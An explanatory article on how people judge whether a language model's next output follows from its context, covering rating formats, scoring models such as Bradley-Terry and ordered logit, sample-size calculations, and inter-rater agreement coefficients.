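# Human judgement of whether a model's next output follows from its context: rating scales, pairwise choice and rater agreement

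## The question put to raters

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge what a language model has written. One common form assesses *contextual fit*, which some chatbot studies call "sensibleness". A rater reads the *context*, which is everything on the screen before the text being judged, then reads the model's next output, the *continuation*, and decides whether it makes sense given the context. Researchers collect these judgements to compare models, check automatic scoring methods and build training data.

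A continuation can be almost anything a model produces. Four invented cases:

- *A chat reply.* A user mentions a nut allergy and asks for a dessert recipe. The model offers an almond cake.
- *A story passage.* A sailor throws his only oar into the sea. In the next paragraph he rows ashore.
- *A step in a proof.* The proof so far has established that the square of a whole number *n* is even. The next line concludes that *n* is even.
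- *An agent's tool call.* An agent, which is a model that acts by operating software, tries to open a file and gets the message that no such file exists. Its next action is to open the same file again.

Only the proof step clearly follows from its context. The other three read well, and a rater notices the fault only if they remember one detail of the context. Even then, the judgement can depend on how much of the context the rater sees. For example, the agent's second attempt is reasonable if another program was about to create the file. A *step label* is a judgement on one step of a longer proof or of an agent's run.

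### Why people do the judging

A cheaper way to score a continuation is to measure how closely it matches a *reference*, a single human-written answer to the same context. The most popular measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and short word sequences. This works poorly for conversation, where good answers can differ completely. Someone who asks a friend about the weekend might hear about a hike, a cold or a broken boiler, and the three answers need not share any important words. Yet a dialogue typically comes with only one recorded answer, as Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. In their survey of evaluation practice, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) conclude that comparison with references becomes less reliable the more open-ended the task is.

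In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) show that matching can be a very poor measure of a reply's quality. They took the ten most common tokens (words and punctuation marks) in a set of human conversations and gave this meaningless string as the answer to every context. The string scored 25.6 on F-1, a measure of word overlap, 3.6 points above a model trained on the data. They also had people write new replies to 60 of the contexts. Raters gave these an average of 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, against 4.25 for the original replies, which count as ideal under a matching score.

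Many researchers now use another language model as the judge. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share with a model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Papers with a model judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human ratings too, so model judges have not entirely replaced human raters. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a model judge compared it with people. In a subset that the researchers read by hand, the median correlation between model and human scores was near or below 0.4 for fluency and for coherence, so human raters are still the standard for such judgements.

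### Fit, specificity, fluency and correctness

Contextual fit is easy to confuse with three other properties. *Specificity* is whether the continuation is tied to this context or would suit many others equally well. *Fluency* is how smoothly and grammatically the continuation reads, whatever it says. *Correctness* is whether the continuation's claims are true and its inferences valid.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm cooking pasta in a hut at 3,000 metres, and after the usual ten minutes it's still hard." Here are five possible replies.

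| Reply | Fits | Specific | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water boils at about 90 °C up there, so pasta cooks more slowly. Give it longer." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Penne takes its name from the Italian word for a quill." | no | no | yes | yes |
| "How annoying! I hope it works out." | yes | no | yes | nothing to check |
| "Water boils hotter at that height, so the outside seals before the middle cooks." | yes | yes | yes | no |
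| "Up there water boil less hot, 90 about, pasta he need more minute." | yes | yes | no | yes |

A rater with a single box marked "good reply" has to weigh these properties against each other, and nobody can tell from the scores how the rater did so. The fourth reply is especially troublesome because it answers the user's problem in confident, well-formed English, and a rater who does not know the physics has no reason to mark it down.

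If a rater can answer a question with the context hidden, the question does not concern whether the output fits its context. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, sort 111 evaluation criteria partly by what the evaluator has to look at. Judging fluency requires only the output, while judging relevance requires the input as well. Other criteria require something outside both, such as a source of facts for checking a factual claim. Their example of poor fit is "Is your bank account overdrawn", which is flawless English but a strange thing to say while giving cooking instructions.

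In real ratings, too, models that match on one property can differ on another. Mehri and Eskenazi scored naturalness and maintaining context separately, each from 1 to 3, for models that chat in an assigned persona. Two of the models scored 2.63 and 2.64 on naturalness, but 2.02 and 2.49 on maintaining context. Similarly, Gehrmann and colleagues report that language quality and coverage of the source hardly correlated in older data on summaries, although good language was a precondition for high coverage. They also distinguish fidelity to the context from truth, because a summary can add a true fact that the source document lacks.

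Some researchers remove the confusion before raters see the text. In *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022) tested whether GPT-2, an early language model, could finish sentences such as "John scared Mary because ..." with a sensible reason. The model tended to repeat itself, so they cut the repetitions by hand and left the core content alone. They also replaced offensive outputs. These edits let raters focus on the reason, but the text they judged was slightly better than what the model had written.

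### What "logical" can mean

Instructions to raters often use the word "logical", which has at least four ordinary readings. It can mean that the continuation is a *plausible next* thing to say or do, that it is *relevant* to the context, that it is *consistent* with the context, or that it is *validly inferred* from the context, so that it must be true if the context is.

Given the context "Every train from platform 2 stops at Ely. Tom's train stopped at Ely", the continuation "So Tom left from platform 2" is the kind of thing people often say, and it is on topic and consistent with the context. But it is not a valid inference, because trains from other platforms may stop at Ely too. "He got off and rang his sister" would fit in a story but cannot be inferred from the context. "Platform 2 trains skip Ely on Sundays" is on topic but contradicts the first sentence. "So Tom's train stopped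 at Ely or the moon is made of cheese" is a valid inference, but people wouldn't normally say it.

A rater who checks only for consistency passes every item except the remark about Sundays, while one who checks for validity passes only the item about the moon. They disagree on two of the four items even though both have rated carefully. More training on the same instruction would help little, but a question that specifies whether to check for consistency or validity would help.

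Published definitions differ in which of these readings they use, often under the same word, "coherence". *Local Knowledge Powered Conversational Agents* (2020) defines a coherent reply as one that matches the topic and discussion of the earlier conversation, which is relevance. *PsyQA* (2021), a Chinese dataset of counselling answers, has raters score relevance separately and uses "coherence" for answers that are logical and well organised. *Rational Sensibility* (2023), on empathetic replies, defines coherence as relevance to the reference answer. That definition is hard to defend because a good reply that differs from the reference should then score badly, a problem that human raters are supposed to solve.

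Huynh and colleagues asked raters whether a continuation was "reasonable" and gave examples to show what makes a good reason. In one of the low-rated sentences, a woman surprises a man "because he was wearing a black suit and a black tie." The sentence is grammatical and contradicts nothing. Its only fault is that the man's clothes don't explain why she surprises him. Huynh and colleagues concede in a footnote that the standard for such a judgement is hard to define.

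### One idea under many names

Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, collected 105 papers from 2016 to 2020 and found more than 27 names for what raters were judging. They sorted the names into seven groups by meaning. The group that concerns the flow of the dialogue holds seven names, all close to contextual fit:

| Name | Papers | Definition after Liang and Li |
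|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 29 | connects with the context |
| Coherence | 18 | connects with the context, or has all its sentences in logical order |
| Consistency | 11 | agrees with known information, including the context and common sense |
| Sensibleness | 6 | is understandable, logically coherent, consistent and in line with common sense |
| Listening | 2 | pays attention to the context |
| Maintain Context | 1 | is a valid continuation of the context |
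| Logic | 1 | reasonably matches the context |

The definitions overlap but are not the same. The false reply about boiling water is relevant by this list's definition, but a rater who knows some physics could fail it on sensibleness, because that definition includes common sense. Liang and Li propose to keep only relevance and consistency from the group, because they think consistency covers logic. This goes too far, since Tom's call to his sister in the train example is consistent with the context but does not follow from it. Liang and Li also treat specificity as the same as sensibleness, which would erase the difference between "How annoying!" and a reply about boiling points.

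The confusion extends beyond chatbots. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation and counted 204 names for what they judged to be 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" stood for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, and "coherence" for eight. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria. Belz and colleagues give an example in which "fluency" covers both grammar and "the correct logic", so the score also depends on whether the text makes sense. They sensibly advise readers to go by the question put to evaluators when the name, definition and question disagree.

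Fluency also seems to be getting less useful for telling chat models apart. Yang and colleagues found that dialogue papers rely on it much less than they used to, probably because nearly all recent models write well.

### The form of the question

Researchers also have to choose a form for the answer. The simplest is a yes/no label. In *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), raters gave each reply three such labels, for fluency, interest and fit with the preceding context. A *Likert rating* scores one output at a time on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5. In a *pairwise choice*, the rater sees two continuations of the same context and picks the better one. *MAUVE* (2021) asked raters, "Which continuation makes more sense, given the context?" They could answer "definitely" or "slightly" for either text or call a tie, with instructions to use the tie for no more than one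 pair in ten.

The right number of points for a scale of fit is not obvious. Mehri and Eskenazi started with a two-point question about maintaining context and switched to three points after a trial round. Huynh and colleagues offered five points, but 42% of the ratings fell on the two lowest, 47% on the two highest and 11% in the middle. When judging a short sentence that gives one reason, people apparently come close to answering yes or no even on a five-point scale.

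Raters can judge each reply in a conversation separately (*per-turn* evaluation) or the whole conversation once (*per-dialogue* evaluation). Each reply may look fine on its own even if the model tells the same anecdote three times, but a single score for the whole conversation cannot show where it went wrong. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, collected judgements at both levels, on eighteen qualities in all.

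Evaluations also differ in where the context comes from. *Static* evaluation uses a fixed set of contexts, so every model answers the same ones. Liang and Li found this to be the most popular arrangement. In a typical example they print, two people chat about a walk in the snow, one points out a snowman, the system answers "Sounds good!", and the rater scores the relevance of that answer. In *interactive* evaluation, the rater talks to the model and judges its replies to their own words. This is closer to real use, but each rater creates a different context, and a weak early reply affects the rest of the conversation. Smith and colleagues describe an interactive version with pairwise choice, in which two models each propose a reply at every turn, the rater picks one, and the conversation continues from there.

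Researchers usually have several people judge each item and report *chance-corrected agreement*, which is the agreement between raters after subtracting the agreement their label frequencies alone would produce. Many also include *catch items*, which have a known right answer and expose raters who are not paying attention. Because rating costs money, it is also useful to measure a format's *sensitivity*, which is how readily it detects a difference between two systems with a given amount of rating.

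## From ratings and choices to scores

Two people rate how much sense the same chatbot reply makes in context, and one gives it 4 out of 5 while the other gives it 2. They may disagree about the reply, or the second person may mark everything two points lower. We can't tell which from these two ratings alone, so turning ratings into scores for systems requires some model of how a rating depends on both the reply and the rater.

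### What a rating contains

The simplest model adds three things:

rating = quality of the item + shift of the rater + noise

The shift is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a strict one. The noise includes people's disagreement with themselves, which can be large. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked people to rate words and phrases on a nine-point scale by how positive or negative they were. The same raters saw 180 of the terms twice, minutes to days apart, and 37% of their second ratings differed from the first.

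Averaging reduces the noise, but it removes raters' shifts from a comparison only if each rater judges every system equally often. Suppose systems X and Y both deserve a 3, Ana rates one point too high and Ben rates one point too low. If each of them rates half of each system's replies, both systems average 3. If Ana rates eight of ten replies from X but only two of ten from Y, and Ben rates the rest, X averages 3.6 and Y averages 2.4.

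The best remedy is to plan in advance which rater scores which outputs. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many small studies from a large set of translation ratings. They measured how often a repeat study put systems in the same order wherever the first study had found a significant difference. For English to German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled that rate compared with unrestricted assignment.

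After collecting the ratings, researchers can standardise them by subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, which gives a *z-score*. A 5 from someone with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes +2, while a 4 from someone with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 becomes +1.5. This removes differences in how strict raters are and how much of the scale they use. It can also remove real differences in quality. If Ana happened to receive better replies, subtracting her mean hides part of their advantage. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because they help most when items were poorly assigned to raters. Standardising can change which system comes first, as it did in one part of *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

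One can also estimate a system's quality and a rater's strictness together. In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018) treat each score as a draw from a normal distribution centred on the system's quality plus a shift for the rater's strictness. They compared three ways of picking words from the same trained chatbot model. On a scale from 1 to 4, the raw averages were 2.56 for greedy search, 2.67 for beam search and 2.80 for iterative beam search. The estimates that account for strictness were 2.30, 2.70 and 2.67, so the top two swapped places. Each estimate had an uncertainty of about 0.25, so the swap shows that iterative beam search's raw lead of 0.13 was weak evidence, but not that beam search is better.

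A single shift up or down the scale can't describe how some raters answer. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) examines judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Raters who leaned towards "neither" tended to avoid both of the other answers, rather than favouring one end of the scale.

### Unequal steps

A Likert rating is *ordinal*, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 2 to 3. Averaging the ratings treats all steps as equal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales made this assumption and only one justified it.

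For contextual fit, the assumption that the steps between points are equal is doubtful, because the step from "doesn't quite make sense" to "makes sense" may matter more than any other. Suppose the five points are worth 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 to a rater. System A always gets a 3, and system B gets a 2 half the time and a 5 the other half. B has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3, but A is worth more to the rater on average, 5 against 4. Standardising doesn't help, because it shifts and stretches the whole scale without changing the relative size of the steps.

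Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can cause the same reversal even when the steps are equal. If a rater rounds every impression up to the next whole number, a system whose replies are all worth 2.9 averages 3. A system whose replies are worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half gets 3s and 4s, so it averages 3.5, although its replies are worth only 2.6 on average. This reversal can happen only when the gap between the systems' true averages is under one point.

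OnlineStatBook, a statistics textbook, describes such reversals as extremely unlikely with real data. That is probably right when the systems' average ratings are far apart. Both examples above require a steady system and an erratic one with similar averages, which isn't unusual when comparing two good language models. Publishing how many times each system received each rating would let readers check for reversals.

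A more careful analysis drops the assumption of equal steps. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, use an *ordered logit* model:

logit P(rating ≤ c) = μ<sub>c</sub> − (system + rater + document)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the thresholds μ<sub>c</sub> mark where one rating ends and the next begins on a hidden scale of quality. The thresholds are estimated from the data, so the steps can have any width. The rater term is again the shift, and the document term accounts for inputs that are hard for every system. Simulations in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) showed that models of this kind detect small differences better than methods that assume equal steps.

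### Sliders and best-worst scaling

A continuous slider avoids coarse rounding. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes a large translation contest in which raters used one to score each translation from 0 to 100. The organisers still had to standardise each rater's scores, because one person may stay between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raters need a shared best and worst example to put their scores on a common scale. A translation contest can supply these examples, but open-ended chat has no single best reply.

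In *best-worst scaling*, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two picks show the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. An item's score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad got more consistent results from best-worst scaling than from a rating scale with the same number of judgements.

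### From choices to a scale

Suppose one rater judges a reply from A and a reply from B. Under the model above, the difference between the two ratings is

(quality of A + shift + noise) − (quality of B + shift + noise)

The shift cancels when a rater compares two outputs, so a strict rater and a lenient one should choose alike. This is the main reason to use pairwise choice, though raters can still differ in taste, for example in how much they like long replies.

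The usual way to turn choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each system *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> and sets

P(i beats j) = exp(θ<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(θ<sub>i</sub>) + exp(θ<sub>j</sub>))

If A beats B 70% of the time, the odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of that, about 0.85. If B also beats C 70% of the time, the gaps add up to about 1.69, and the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. Researchers can therefore rank many systems without comparing every pair.

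Only the differences between strengths matter, since adding 10 to every strength leaves the win probabilities unchanged. A leaderboard therefore has to fix one system's score arbitrarily. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, set one older model's score at 1,114. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people compare games built by coding agents, converts the strengths into expected win rates against an average opponent. Win rates are easier to read, but they still depend on which systems are the opponents.

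The model also assumes that all systems lie on one line. Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, give a possible counterexample. On their scale, a chatbot trained on film subtitles led the chatbot Cakechat by 0.46, and Cakechat led a chatbot trained on Twitter by 0.53. The subtitle chatbot should then lead the Twitter chatbot by about 1, but the two came out level. Each gap had an uncertainty of nearly 0.3, so chance may explain part of the mismatch.

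### Ties, order and two bad replies

The basic model has no place for ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) mentions one reason for them, which is that a judge's perception may be too blunt for a small difference. Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20, and 40 are ties. The gap between A and B depends on what the analyst does with the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Gap in strength |
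|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.69 |
| Count half a win for each side | 0.41 |
| Rao-Kupper model | 0.49 |
| Davidson model | 0.69 |

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the last two models. Rao and Kupper assume that a rater declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold, which the analyst estimates from the data. Davidson makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, so ties are most common between equally strong systems. With only two systems, the score gap in Davidson's model depends only on the ratio of wins to losses.

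Chatbot Arena in effect counts a draw as half a win for each system. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains that a draw therefore narrows the gap between the two systems' ratings. That makes sense if the draw shows that the systems are equally good. But if a user writes only "thanks!", almost any polite answer will do, so a draw gives little information about either system.

Raters may also favour whichever reply they see first. If two systems are equal but people pick the first reply 60% of the time, a system that always comes first will seem to win 60% of comparisons. Randomising the order brings its expected win rate back to 50%. Raters still favour the first reply, but this now adds noise instead of helping one system.

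A more serious limitation is that a win shows only that raters preferred one reply to another. Suppose a user asks for the next train to Leeds. One system answers "Trains are fun" and the other "Leeds is lovely in spring". Raters might prefer the second reply 80% of the time, although neither makes sense as an answer. Two excellent systems could produce the same win rate. *3D GameDev Arena* lets voters answer "both bad", but counts this as half a win for each side, like a tie. The score therefore can't distinguish two failures from two successes. The results need to list the share of "both bad" votes separately.

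Pairwise choices also don't record how much better one output is than the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system can win more than half its comparisons and still be the one people like less. For example, it might be slightly better in six contexts out of ten and produce complete nonsense in the other four.

### Pooling the turns of a conversation

When a rater chooses between two replies at every turn, researchers have to combine those choices into a score. Smith and colleagues compare several rules for doing this. If system A wins *x* turns and system B wins *y*, A's *linear* win rate is x / (x + y). The *winner-takes-all* rule gives the whole conversation to whichever system won more turns, and the win rate is the share of conversations won. A squared version, x² / (x² + y²), lies in between. If A wins four turns of a conversation and B wins two, the conversation counts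 as 67% for A under the linear rule, 100% under winner-takes-all and 80% under the squared version.

Winner-takes-all scoring usually makes the leader look stronger. Smith and colleagues compared the chatbot BlenderBot with a version that had no training on dialogue datasets. When raters chose which reply they would prefer in a long conversation, BlenderBot's win rate was 82% with linear scoring and 93% with winner-takes-all scoring over the same turns. But against a much smaller BlenderBot, its win rate fell from 52% with linear scoring to 49% with winner-takes-all.

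Much of the increase comes from how the score is calculated. If A has a 60% chance of winning each turn independently, it wins a majority of turns in 68% of five-turn conversations and 75% of eleven-turn ones, so winner-takes-all rates from conversations of different lengths are not comparable.

The winner-takes-all rule also discards information, because a 3–2 win counts as much as a 5–0 win. Smith and colleagues split their ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of work and measured how much the win rate varied between blocks. For the large and small BlenderBots, the standard deviation was 8 percentage points with the linear rule and 24 with winner-takes-all. They went back to single turns for their significance tests because winner-takes-all left too few data points.

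But choices on single turns aren't independent. The same person makes all the choices in a conversation, usually on one topic, and each chosen reply becomes part of the context for the next turn, so picking a reply about dogs affects which later replies fit. The binomial test that Smith and colleagues used assumes the choices are independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of their results.

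Ignoring such dependence can produce many false positives. Steen and Markert simulated ratings of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three people judged everything, a standard test found a "significant" difference about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Steen and Markert recommend either using a statistical model with rater and document effects or averaging within each group of related judgements before testing. For conversations, averaging gives one linear win rate per conversation, provided each rater judges only one conversation.

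### How many choices are enough

Suppose A's true win rate is 55%, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%. This chance is the study's *power*. The researcher also accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the systems are equal. The required number of independent choices is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. With 780 choices, an observed win rate above about 53.5% is significant, and a system with a true win rate of 55% exceeds that threshold in four studies out of five.

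| True win rate | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52.5% | about 3,140 |

Halving one model's lead over another roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to decide which is better. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, found a similar pattern in simulations that required more certainty. In settings equivalent to win rates of about 61%, 56% and 53%, a decision took on average 338, 1,440 and 4,491 labels respectively.

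The number of choices needed rises further when choices from the same conversation are correlated. A common correction multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is that correlation. With five turns and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 780 choices to about 1,400, or from 156 conversations to about 280.

Many studies are much smaller than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons based on Likert ratings, and 69% of them used 100 items or fewer. With 100 independent pairwise choices, a study has 80% power only if the better system wins about 64% of the time, though ratings need a different calculation.

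When the goal is to rank systems, a fixed budget is better spent on labelling new items than on repeat judgements of old ones. In the middle setting of Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues, a decision took 1,440 labels with one rater per item and 3,647 with a majority vote of seven. Steen and Markert reach the same conclusion for ratings of summaries, and Riley and colleagues for ratings of translations. Anyone who needs a trustworthy label for each item, or wants to measure agreement, still needs several raters per item.

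### Choosing contexts that separate systems

The methods so far weight every context equally, but some contexts distinguish between systems much better than others. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of students and the usefulness of exam questions at the same time. Sedoc and Ungar apply it to next-turn comparisons of chatbots. They treat each pair of chatbots as a student and each prompt as an exam question, and "ability" means how much better one chatbot in the pair is than the other.

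Typically, three raters see both replies to a prompt and pick one or call a tie. The votes for B minus the votes for A give a net rating from −3 to 3. For a pair *i* and a prompt *j*, the model is

P(net rating ≥ c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>jc</sub>)))

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is B's advantage over A, b<sub>jc</sub> is how hard it is to reach a net rating of *c* on this prompt, and α<sub>j</sub> is the prompt's *discrimination*. On a prompt with b = 0 and α = 2, raising B's advantage from 0 to 1 raises the probability of reaching that rating from 50% to 88%. If α is 0.3, the same improvement raises it only to 57%, so raters would have to judge many more prompts of this kind to notice the improvement.

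Sedoc and Ungar had 200 prompts and 20 comparisons between systems. They repeatedly set one comparison aside, used the other 19 to choose the prompts that best separated systems, and tested those prompts on the comparison they had set aside. The best 100 prompts measured the difference between systems as precisely as all 200, while 100 random prompts did clearly worse. Prompts with too little context often separate systems poorly. For example, "Not really" on its own gives a chatbot almost nothing to respond to.

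The best prompts also depend on how good the systems are. "My name is David. What is my name?" can expose a weak chatbot, but two strong ones will both pass. A question about the purpose of being intelligent may separate them better. Prompts that worked for the chatbots of 2020 are therefore unlikely to be the best for current models.

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues point out that the saving comes only after an initial round of rating, because the method needs judgements to learn which prompts are useful. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) avoids this by fitting the model to automatic scores, although such scores are a weak guide to whether a chat reply makes sense. If researchers keep only the contexts on which systems differ most, a plain win rate will also overstate the winner's lead in ordinary conversation, where many contexts are easy for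 both systems.

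## How agreement between raters is measured

If two people often disagree about whether the same chatbot replies are sensible, a system's score depends on who labelled them. Researchers therefore publish a measure of agreement alongside their scores. The simplest is the percentage of replies on which the raters agree. The alternatives are coefficients that equal 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

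### Raw agreement

*Raw agreement* between two raters is the share of items to which they give the same label. With more than two raters, the term has several meanings. Suppose five people judge a reply and four of them say it makes sense. Six of the ten pairs of raters agree, so pairwise agreement is 60%. But 80% of the raters side with the majority, and a researcher who counts only unanimous items would record a disagreement.

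On a rating scale, raw agreement also depends on what counts as a match. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had two people score each model answer from 1 to 5. In 83.85% of cases the two scores were identical or one point apart. But two people picking scores at random would come that close 52% of the time, or 78% of the time if they picked only from 2, 3 and 4.

### Subtracting chance

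Most chance-corrected coefficients for labels have the same form:

coefficient = (p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>a</sub> is the raw agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate p<sub>e</sub>.

*Cohen's kappa*, from Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, is for two raters and labels without an order. It assumes that a guessing rater would still use each label as often as that rater really did:

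p<sub>e</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>Ak</sub> p<sub>Bk</sub>

where p<sub>Ak</sub> is the share of items to which rater A gave label *k*. Suppose two people judge 100 continuations. Both say "yes, it makes sense" to 85 and "no" to 5, and they split on the other 10, five each way. Each rater said "yes" to 90, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Raw agreement is 0.90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

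*Fleiss' kappa* handles any fixed number of raters per item. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives its two parts as

p<sub>a</sub> = average over items of Σ<sub>k</sub> r<sub>ik</sub>(r<sub>ik</sub> − 1) / (r(r − 1))

p<sub>e</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> p̄<sub>k</sub>²

where r<sub>ik</sub> is the number of raters who gave item *i* the label *k*, *r* is the number of raters per item, and p̄<sub>k</sub> is the overall share of label *k*. The first line is pairwise agreement. For four votes against one it gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / 20 = 0.6, as above. The second line pools everyone's labels, so it ignores differences in leniency. If all ten splits in the example went the same way, one rater would have said "yes" to 95 replies and the other to 85. Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.46, while Fleiss' kappa would stay at 0.44.

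*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through a case in which two people label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so D<sub>o</sub> is 0.4. The twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so D<sub>e</sub>, the probability that two labels drawn at random differ, is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095, which means that 60% agreement is barely better than chance here.

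With many items and no missing labels, Krippendorff's alpha for unordered labels is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Its advantage is that the number of labels per item can vary, as it often does when crowd workers skip items. An item with only one label is left out because there is no other label to compare it with. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose alpha as the standard measure because there are so many coefficients that researchers are unsure which to choose.

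### Near misses on a scale

On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5, but the formulas so far count both as plain disagreements. The *ordinal* version of alpha weights each disagreement between a lower rating *c* and a higher rating *k* by

(n<sub>c</sub>/2 + n<sub>c+1</sub> + … + n<sub>k−1</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>/2)²

where n<sub>g</sub> is the number of times raters gave the rating *g*. In an example from Krippendorff, the ratings 1 to 5 occur 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times. A disagreement between 1 and 2 has a weight of (4.5 + 6.5)² = 121, and one between 1 and 4 has a weight of 900. Confusing 4 with 5 has a weight of only 16, because raters seldom used either. Alpha for these data is 0.743 if the ratings count as unordered labels and 0.815 if they count as ordered.

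This choice can make a bigger difference in practice. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people score a university chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. Ordinal alpha was higher than Fleiss' kappa for the same scores (0.687 versus 0.519) because raters often split between 1 and 2.

The *intraclass correlation* is for numerical ratings, such as slider scores, or Likert ratings if one accepts that the steps are equal. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) cover it together with kappa in their review *Beyond kappa*. It follows from the model in which a rating is the sum of the item's quality, the rater's shift and noise:

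ICC = V<sub>quality</sub> / (V<sub>quality</sub> + V<sub>shift</sub> + V<sub>noise</sub>)

Each V is a variance. If quality has a variance of 1 and shift and noise have 0.5 each, the intraclass correlation is 0.50. A second version, called *consistency*, leaves out V<sub>shift</sub> and gives 0.67. It is appropriate when every rater scores every item, because a strict rater then lowers all the scores equally. When different people rate different systems, strictness can distort the comparison, so the first version is appropriate.

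### When almost every reply fits

In a second set, the same two raters both say "yes" to 45 continuations, both say "no" to 45, and disagree on 10. Raw agreement is 90%, the same as in the earlier example.

| Both yes / both no / split | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 5 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When most labels are "yes", chance agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.82, so kappa nearly halves. This is the *prevalence problem*. In a more extreme case from Gwet, two raters agreed on 118 of 125 people, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.03.

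Gwet's remedy, the coefficient *AC1*, estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters guess on some items and label all the others correctly. A guess between two labels matches the other rater's label half the time. For the share of items that involve guessing, Gwet uses 4p(1 − p), where *p* is the overall share of "yes" labels. This equals 1 when the labels are evenly divided and approaches 0 when nearly all are the same. Multiplying the two gives

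p<sub>e</sub> = 2p(1 − p)

For the 85/5/10 set, p<sub>e</sub> is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88.

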